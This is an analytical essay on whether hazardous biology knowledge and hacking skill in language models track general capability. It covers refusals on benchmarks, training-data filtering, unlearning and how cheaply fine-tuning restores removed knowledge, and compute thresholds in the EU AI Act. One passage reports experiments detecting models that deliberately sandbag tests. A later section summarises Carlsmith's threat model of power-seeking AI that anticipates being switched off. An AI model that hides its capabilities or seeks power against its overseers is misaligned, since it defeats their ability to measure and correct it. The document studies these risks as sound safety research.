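Refusal itself isn't one consistent tendency. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81 language models' responses to 398 harmful requests from HarmBench, a popular refusal test. It compared statistical models with a single refusal tendency to ones with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On responses held back from fitting, the best single-tendency model assigned a typical probability of 72% to what the language model did,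 and the three-tendency model assigned 77%.

The copyright requests account for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends partly on whether it has memorised it, which has little to do with caution. But after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright requests, separating direct requests from those set in a scenario still improved prediction slightly. When they sorted the requests by type of harm, the correlations between areas other than copyright were often between 0.65 and 0.85. A model that refuses requests about chemical or biological harm will usually refuse requests about cybercrime too, though not always to the same degree.

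### When refusals distort a test of knowledge

Refusal also affects tests meant to measure knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it. They counted each refusal as wrong, so the model could not have scored more than 33.4%, however much it knew. If it knew 80% of the answers and refused at random, it would have scored about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

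If developers of the most capable models train them to refuse these questions, the correlation between WMDP and the general score will weaken, and dangerous knowledge will seem less related to general capability even though only the models' behaviour has changed. This is a reason to prefer Ren and colleagues' older figures to a simple repeat of their calculation on today's models. A better repeat would test versions of the models without refusal training, or report refusals separately from wrong answers.

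Desai and colleagues put WMDP in a group called "unsafe behavior" with tests of sycophancy and of tendencies linked to the risks of advanced AI. They found that this group followed general capability closely. After they reversed the scores, one ability per model predicted answers on these benchmarks and on capability benchmarks nearly as well as separate abilities did (separating them gave an improvement of 0.016, compared with 0.012 between capability benchmarks). But the group mixes what a model knows with what it tends to do, so its average can't replace a separate result for hazardous knowledge.

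A model might also deliberately hide its capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for statistical traces of altered behaviour. One check flags improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. It detected at least 90% of cases in which a model changed its behaviour on some questions, but only 35% of cases in which it changed on all of them. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to between 94 and 97%.

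Those percentages come with a 10% false-alarm rate for the first check alone. The models were following a simple instruction, and a model that had learned to evade detection might be harder to catch. The experiment also used HarmBench, so the checks detected unusual refusals. Similar methods might work on tests of dangerous skill, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

### Does knowledge amount to ability?

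Answering multiple-choice questions about a subject is easier than applying the knowledge. Someone could know a great deal about laboratory methods and still fail in the lab, because practical work also requires careful handling and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. WMDP measures only knowledge, which is why the WMDP paper calls it a proxy.

Even a very strong correlation between general score and knowledge places only loose limits on how the general score relates to practical ability. Let r be the correlation between general score and hazardous knowledge, and s the correlation between hazardous knowledge and the practical help a model can give. The correlation between general score and practical help must then lie within this range:

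rs ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)]

With r at 0.86 and s at an invented value of 0.6, the correlation between practical help and the general score could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.92. Practical help might therefore follow the general score very closely or hardly at all, and finding out which would require measuring practical help directly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use language models. Of those with access to the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar in every other respect, so the trial is much better evidence about cause and effect than any correlation between benchmarks.

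The percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a wide range of compatible effects, from the models cutting the chance of success by nearly 80% to almost tripling it. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit for novices, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

Completing the whole sequence was also so hard that help with individual steps could easily go unnoticed. If a novice has a 56% chance of getting through each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is 0.56⁵, or 5.5%. If a model raised the chance at each step to 60%, the completion rate would rise to 7.8%. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

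The trial does show that a model's high score on biology questions doesn't automatically make a novice who uses it competent in the laboratory. But it compared people who had models with people who didn't, so it doesn't establish whether stronger models give more practical help than weaker ones. The models were from mid-2025, and later ones may explain procedures better or identify more of a user's mistakes. The result for novices also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might benefit more from specialised advice.

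### Hacking skill in 2026

Computer hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because the model can carry out the task itself. Researchers put the model in a simulated network or give it a program with a known weakness and record how far it gets. These tests measure ability much more directly than multiple-choice questions.

In 2026, a new model prompted a debate about whether this ability had jumped. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview so capable at hacking that it first offered the model to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking and security benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and compared the model with the trend since early 2025:

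| Model | Months ahead of the cyber trend | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

On the general index, the 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took about 14 months. At that pace, seven months corresponds to about 10 points, with a range from about 4 to 19. The lead is substantial, but the intervals for the two models overlap.

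Much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 came from four benchmarks, including one made by Anthropic. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests, so those tests would hardly have shown a real difference between them. Harder tests can show a difference, but they can also favour a model that happens to be good at what they measure. Confusion about versions added to the disagreement, because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview whose cyber abilities were very close to GPT-5.5's.

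The jump was also uneven within cybersecurity. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting known software weaknesses, but less clear evidence that it was better at finding new ones. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the average for 2025. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if someone had paid for as much searching.

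A case with fewer such complications suggests a smaller improvement. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. One program is a small sample, and there may have been little left to find. But two skills that any attacker needs seem to have improved by different amounts in the same model, so even "hacking ability" may not rise or fall as a single skill.

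### Has hacking skill moved ahead of general skill?

A model can be ahead of the cyber trend because it is unusually good at hacking or at everything. To tell which, we need to compare its cyber score with its general score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to do this. To calculate a domain score, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the model's capability from its scores in that domain alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better in mathematics than in other subjects.

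The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch adds 34 of them for the current cyber index. This makes comparing the cyber and general scores more informative than the same comparison for mathematics, where the same benchmarks count towards both scores. Some models with a cyber score, including the early version of Mythos Preview, have no general score, so the index can't show whether Mythos Preview's hacking skill was unusual given its other abilities.

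Domain scores also can't show whether hacking has steadily improved faster than other skills over several years, because Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on each scale. If the gap between those two models was 4 units in hacking and 2 in mathematics before this adjustment, both gaps would become 20 points, and the faster progress in hacking would no longer show. The scores can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a developer whose models become relatively better at hacking.

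Cyber ability showed some signs of diverging from general ability in 2026. The best general ECI scores stayed close to their earlier trend, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found cyber ability above its earlier trends. This could have happened because developers started putting more effort into hacking-related skills, or because progress in programming helped with hacking more than with most subjects. But the institute used its own tasks and a different set of models, so differences in measurement could explain part of the contrast.

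Progress in hacking looks different when measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus Research estimated how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. By early 2026, it had reached about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

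Doubling every 5.7 months means growing more than fourfold in a year, which is compatible with a steady rise on the ECI because steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A better comparison is how much each measure accelerated. The hacking measure grew about 1.7 times as fast after 2024 as over the whole period, and Ho and colleagues found that general progress roughly doubled in speed after April 2024. If both estimates are right, hacking and general progress sped up at about the same time and by a similar amount. The periods don't match exactly, though, and Lewis's doubts about the general acceleration apply here too.

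The industry's view is closer to this second reading. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the cyber capabilities of leading models follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in appearing to be in control of what they build. But its claim doesn't really contradict Epoch's result. A skill can rise with general capability for years even if one model is several months ahead of the trend, and a seven-month lead is small compared with models' progress in hacking since 2019.

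Nobody has a comparable measure for biology. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but a biology score would need tests of practical ability that many developers run in the same way, on models that don't refuse to answer. Until such tests exist, the evidence that dangerous biological capabilities follow the general score will come mainly from multiple-choice tests of older models, and the two could start to diverge without anyone being able to detect it.

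## Does correlation mean that useful and dangerous skills cannot be separated?

Hazardous knowledge and hacking skill have mostly risen along with general capability. Lockstep adds that nobody can hold them back separately, and the full argument for it has four premises:

1. One dimension accounts for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores.
2. That dimension reflects an ability that carries over to tasks nobody has measured.
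3. Dangerous skills depend heavily on that ability.
4. The dependence survives deliberate attempts to break it.

The conclusion needs all four.

### From benchmark scores to dangerous skills

The claim that one dimension dominates is fairly easy to accept, although that dimension explained less of the variance in Epoch AI's more varied set of tests. Someone who believes that useful and dangerous skills improve in lockstep can reply that the general score doesn't have to predict every skill. Being unusually bad at operating office software doesn't make a model safer, so the important question is how closely dangerous skills follow the general score.

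Ruan and colleagues have the best evidence that the dimension carries over to other tasks, because their formulas predicted the scores of later models. Kearns objects that the dominant factor may reflect little more than a model's size. Epoch AI raises the possibility that developers work on each skill separately, in which case "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

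Dangerous skills may still improve in either case. If the factor only reflects size, larger models will still know more about pathogens. If developers work on each skill separately, they will still fund biology and programming because customers want them. In that second case, though, a developer could stop funding a dangerous skill, so the skills would not have to rise together even if they always had.

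Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, correlated with the general score at 0.81 to 0.88. Ren and colleagues compare this with a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university admissions tests that measure nearly the same thing. But knowledge is not the same as practical ability, and language models gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory trial. Researchers can test hacking ability directly, and it has broadly increased with general capability. The third premise therefore looks sound for hazardous knowledge and hacking, but unsettled for laboratory work.

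### Correlation and intervention

Taller adults usually weigh more, so height and weight correlate, but a diet can lower a person's weight without making them shorter. A table of heights and weights couldn't show this, because it only compares people as they are.

A score table has the same limitation. Nearly every model in it comes from a developer who wanted a model that was good at everything and trained it on a broad mixture of text. An invented example shows how this could produce a perfect correlation between two unrelated skills. Suppose general skill depends only on the amount of ordinary text, hazardous knowledge depends only on the amount of hazardous text, and each rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase. The developers of models X, Y and Z take the web as it comes, with one hazardous token for every thousand ordinary ones:

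| Model | Ordinary text (tokens) | Hazardous text (tokens) | General skill | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 40 | 20 |
| Y | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 50 | 30 |
| Z | 100 trillion | 100 billion | 60 | 40 |
| Z, filtered | 100 trillion | 100 million | 60 | 10 |

Across models X, Y and Z, the correlation between general skill and hazardous knowledge is exactly 1. A line through the three models' scores predicts a hazardous knowledge score of 40 for any model with a general skill score of 60, but the filtered version of Z scores only 10.

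If models instead work out hazardous facts by reasoning from ordinary text, X, Y and Z could have exactly the same scores, but filtering would achieve nothing. The only way to find out which account is right is to train a model on filtered data.

A developer might reduce a model's hazardous knowledge and still find that it increases as the models get larger, just as a diet can slow a growing child's weight gain without stopping it.

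### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, varying only the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filters, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version passed those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless.

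WMDP's biology questions measured hazardous knowledge in two formats. In the first, the model saw all four options together. In the second, it rated each answer without seeing the others, so it couldn't compare them for clues. Random guessing scores 25% in both. The general average covers four ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Training text | Hazardous knowledge, options shown | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | General average |
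|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword filter and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the keyword filter, the average of the two hazardous scores fell from 39.7% to 29.9%, about two thirds of the way to random guessing, while the general average fell by only half a point. This is direct evidence against the fourth premise, at least for factual knowledge in models of this size.

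Some of the 35% that remained when the options were visible may come from skill at taking tests. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues could have remained.

The general averages rule out a large decline in general ability, but they are not precise enough to rule out a small one. One of the four benchmarks, which asks for the last word of a passage, varied between 47% and 54% among the filtered models, so a difference of a point or two in the average means little.

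O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to test whether the models had kept their knowledge of harmless biology. They left out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP, so we can't tell from their results how much useful virology the filter removed, which would matter to a vaccine researcher. It must have removed some, since one WMDP question is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently, and people who develop gene therapies need to know that.

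Filters also remove a lot of text by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one filter caught 98% of the hazardous material with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removed was harmless.

### Filtering single words, and filtering at scale

Filtering discards less useful text when it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. An article about growing vegetables without soil could then stay in the training text with only its remarks about salmonella blanked out. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have real dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving biology and everything else.

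Their largest filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. Its answers to common medical questions were rated a tenth to a twentieth as correct as the unfiltered model's. It was also easier than the unfiltered model to train to refuse medical questions.

Rathi and Radford also found that, for their largest models, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute of a token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, and about 1/30 of the compute of a document-filtered model. The gap was smaller in smaller models, so filtering became more effective with scale. If capabilities rose in lockstep, filtering should become less effective with scale, because a more capable model should be better at filling in what the filter took out.

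The filtered models did still improve at medicine as they grew, only more slowly. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured this kind of leftover improvement in a different setting. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as ordinary language models learn to continue text. The researchers trained such models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. The table gives the gain in average correlation from the smallest size to the largest:

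| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got 36% of the improvement on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) and nearly all of it on the other proteins. So filtering greatly weakened the link between general progress and the unwanted skill but did not remove it. Some of the 36% may have come from non-viral relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in.

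The average also hides large differences between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Maiwald and colleagues found that, on a related test of predicting sequences, filtering reduced performance most where the unfiltered model did best. A developer worried about a particular virus would have to test the model on that virus.

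### Removing knowledge after training

Most developers can't afford to retrain a large model every time they identify a new hazard. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model instead. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's internal signals away from patterns associated with hazardous text as the model answers. In Zephyr-7B, a small model, this lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the MMLU score fell from 58.9% to about 58%.

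A score so close to guessing may mean that the method removed too much. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, 20 of which turned out to be harmless. One asked for the command that changes a file's permissions. Suppose Zephyr-7B guessed on the 108 hazardous questions and kept its usual 43% on the harmless ones:

(108 × 25% + 20 × 43%) / 128 ≈ 28%

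If the model had known the answers to all the harmless questions, it would have scored about 37%. It scored 26.5%, which is below both that figure and 28%. The gap from 28% is small enough to be chance, but the model may have lost some ordinary computing knowledge, and MMLU covers so many subjects that its average would hardly change as a result.

A bigger problem for unlearning is that the knowledge comes back easily. In an experiment from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr-7B answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly after a standard unlearning method. Fine-tuning, or further training, on 60 samples of the hazardous text raised its score to 63%. So few samples can't have taught the model the answers to so many questions, so the unlearning method had probably blocked access to the knowledge and left most of it in place.

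*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning. Newer methods do somewhat better. With the extra protection that *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proposes, the same 60 samples raised the score to only 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that its method lets less knowledge return, even when the models compared had initially forgotten equal amounts.

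### How durable is filtering?

Dangerous skills are harder to restore in a filtered model, because it has to be taught material it never learned. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The advantage can be smaller. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, reversing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning, but reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

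Even the most durable of these safeguards is cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost less than $100 in computing time, and the cost for their own largest protein model was at most about $80. The hazardous text may be harder to get than the computing time. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and suggest that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. They don't know how much an attacker could achieve with worse material.

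These results are the best reply that a defender of the fourth premise has, but they support a narrower claim, that developers can't control what knowledge a model will later contain once they publish its parameters. If they keep the parameters on their own servers, they can keep the filtered knowledge out by refusing to fine-tune the model on hazardous text. A filtered model that relearns virology from virology texts doesn't show that general ability produces knowledge of virology.

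Users can still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers on sensitive biology, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

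The filter had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason about them, which is the same ability that makes the model useful. The fourth premise is closest to being right here. The practical risk depends on how hard the facts are to find, since a person who can look them up for the model could also read them directly.

This weakness could help the vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes another approach, which confines the hazardous knowledge to a designated set of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters to make a public version and keep the complete model for approved researchers. *DETER* (2026) explores using the text that a filter would discard to make the finished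 model harder to fine-tune on the subject.

### Planning and strategic awareness

Biology facts come from a fairly small set of documents, which is probably why filtering them out of the training data works. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well on general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. Planning is a capability rather than a tendency, but it would be at least as hard to filter out. Recipes, novels, computer programs and business reports all contain plans, and a filter that removed all such texts would leave little useful training data.

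Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why planning might be dangerous. He worries that an AI system with the wrong objectives could try to gain power over people because power would help it achieve almost anything. To do this, it would need to be very good at something that confers power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. It would also need agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans towards an objective using a model of the world. Finally, it would need strategic awareness, which means that this model is good enough to predict what would happen if the system gained or lost power, for example if people tried to switch it off.

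He doubts that developers will want to do without these abilities. Running an experiment or selling a product requires choosing actions by their likely results, and a system that can't do this is much less useful. He also thinks that training on huge amounts of web text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its situation, and that planning could develop in a sophisticated enough system even if nobody intended it.

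Carlsmith takes the idea of limiting capabilities seriously. An AI system that excels at medical research but can't hack, persuade or invest seems much less dangerous than one that can do everything, and it might be just as useful for curing cancer. A company could also divide a job like a chief executive's among several systems, none of which would pursue the company's long-term profit. One would propose plans, a second would predict earnings, a third would predict whether human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would split the plan into tasks.

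However, the four systems together would plan as effectively as a single agent, though people could do some of the steps themselves and check the results. Carlsmith expects competition to push people out as they become the slowest part of the process. General systems are also easier to adapt when the work changes. A narrow system can still be dangerous if its specialty is hacking or designing viruses.

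Carlsmith cites Eric Drexler's work as the main source of disagreement. Drexler is more optimistic about specialised systems and disputes that human involvement must hold AI back. Carlsmith answers that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, and that an agent could be dangerous without either. Carlsmith takes other doubts from an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel, who observes that many valuable tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning.

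Carlsmith accepts that people have often wrongly assumed that a machine must do a task the way humans do. The self-driving cars he knew of, for example, had little of the broad understanding of the world that one might have expected them to need. He would find it a substantial comfort if agents with strategic awareness turned out not to be especially useful.

Since 2021, the market has mostly gone the way he expected. Developers now compete to build models that can carry out long tasks, and scores on agentic tests correlated strongly with the general factor in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis. But this correlation doesn't show whether planning can be separated from other skills. None of the filtering and unlearning experiments described above tried to remove planning while keeping the rest, so nobody has evidence for planning comparable to what *Deep Ignorance* provides for biology.

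Strategic awareness may be easier to limit than planning, because part of it is factual knowledge. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a narrower precondition, that a system knows it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. Much of this knowledge presumably comes from text about AI, which a developer could filter out of the training data. A capable model might still infer it from other clues, as Carlsmith warns. Filtering would also make the model less useful to customers who want help with AI research.

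Developers can limit some abilities through design instead. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can't keep improving from experience, and a model without internet access has fewer ways to act on a plan. Both limits also make the model less useful. Carlsmith thinks developers' strong incentives to build more capable systems are a problem for any strategy of this kind, because a limit that works today may be obsolete once competitors do without it.

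### Rules triggered by compute or a general score

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results.

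If all four premises were true, such a trigger would be close to ideal. Compute would predict both danger and usefulness, and separate tests for dangerous skills would add little. A government that wanted less danger would have to accept less capable models, so it could simply lower the threshold.

If only the fourth premise fails, compute is still a sensible way to decide which models to test, but a poor way to decide how to treat them afterwards. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* had almost the same general scores, and each took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP to train, with filtering adding less than 1%. At a larger scale, both would cross the compute threshold, although one knows far less about biological threats. A rule that imposed the same restrictions on both would give developers no reason to filter.

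Filtered models whose parameters are public need a tougher test. Fine-tuning a *Deep Ignorance* model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 0.04% of the compute used to train it. A threshold based on total compute would not catch such a small addition. Regulators could instead require developers to try to restore the dangerous knowledge before release and report how much text and money it took.

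If dangerous skills don't depend much on general ability, a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold, and it isn't a general-purpose model. Specialised biological models would need rules based on what they can do or on their training data.

The case for using a general measure to trigger supervision is stronger for planning. As long as nobody can separate planning from the skills customers pay for, a high general score is a reason to expect that a model can plan well, whatever the developer has filtered out. A regulator worried about power-seeking systems could therefore use compute or a general score to decide which models need close supervision, then test those models directly for planning ability and situational awareness.
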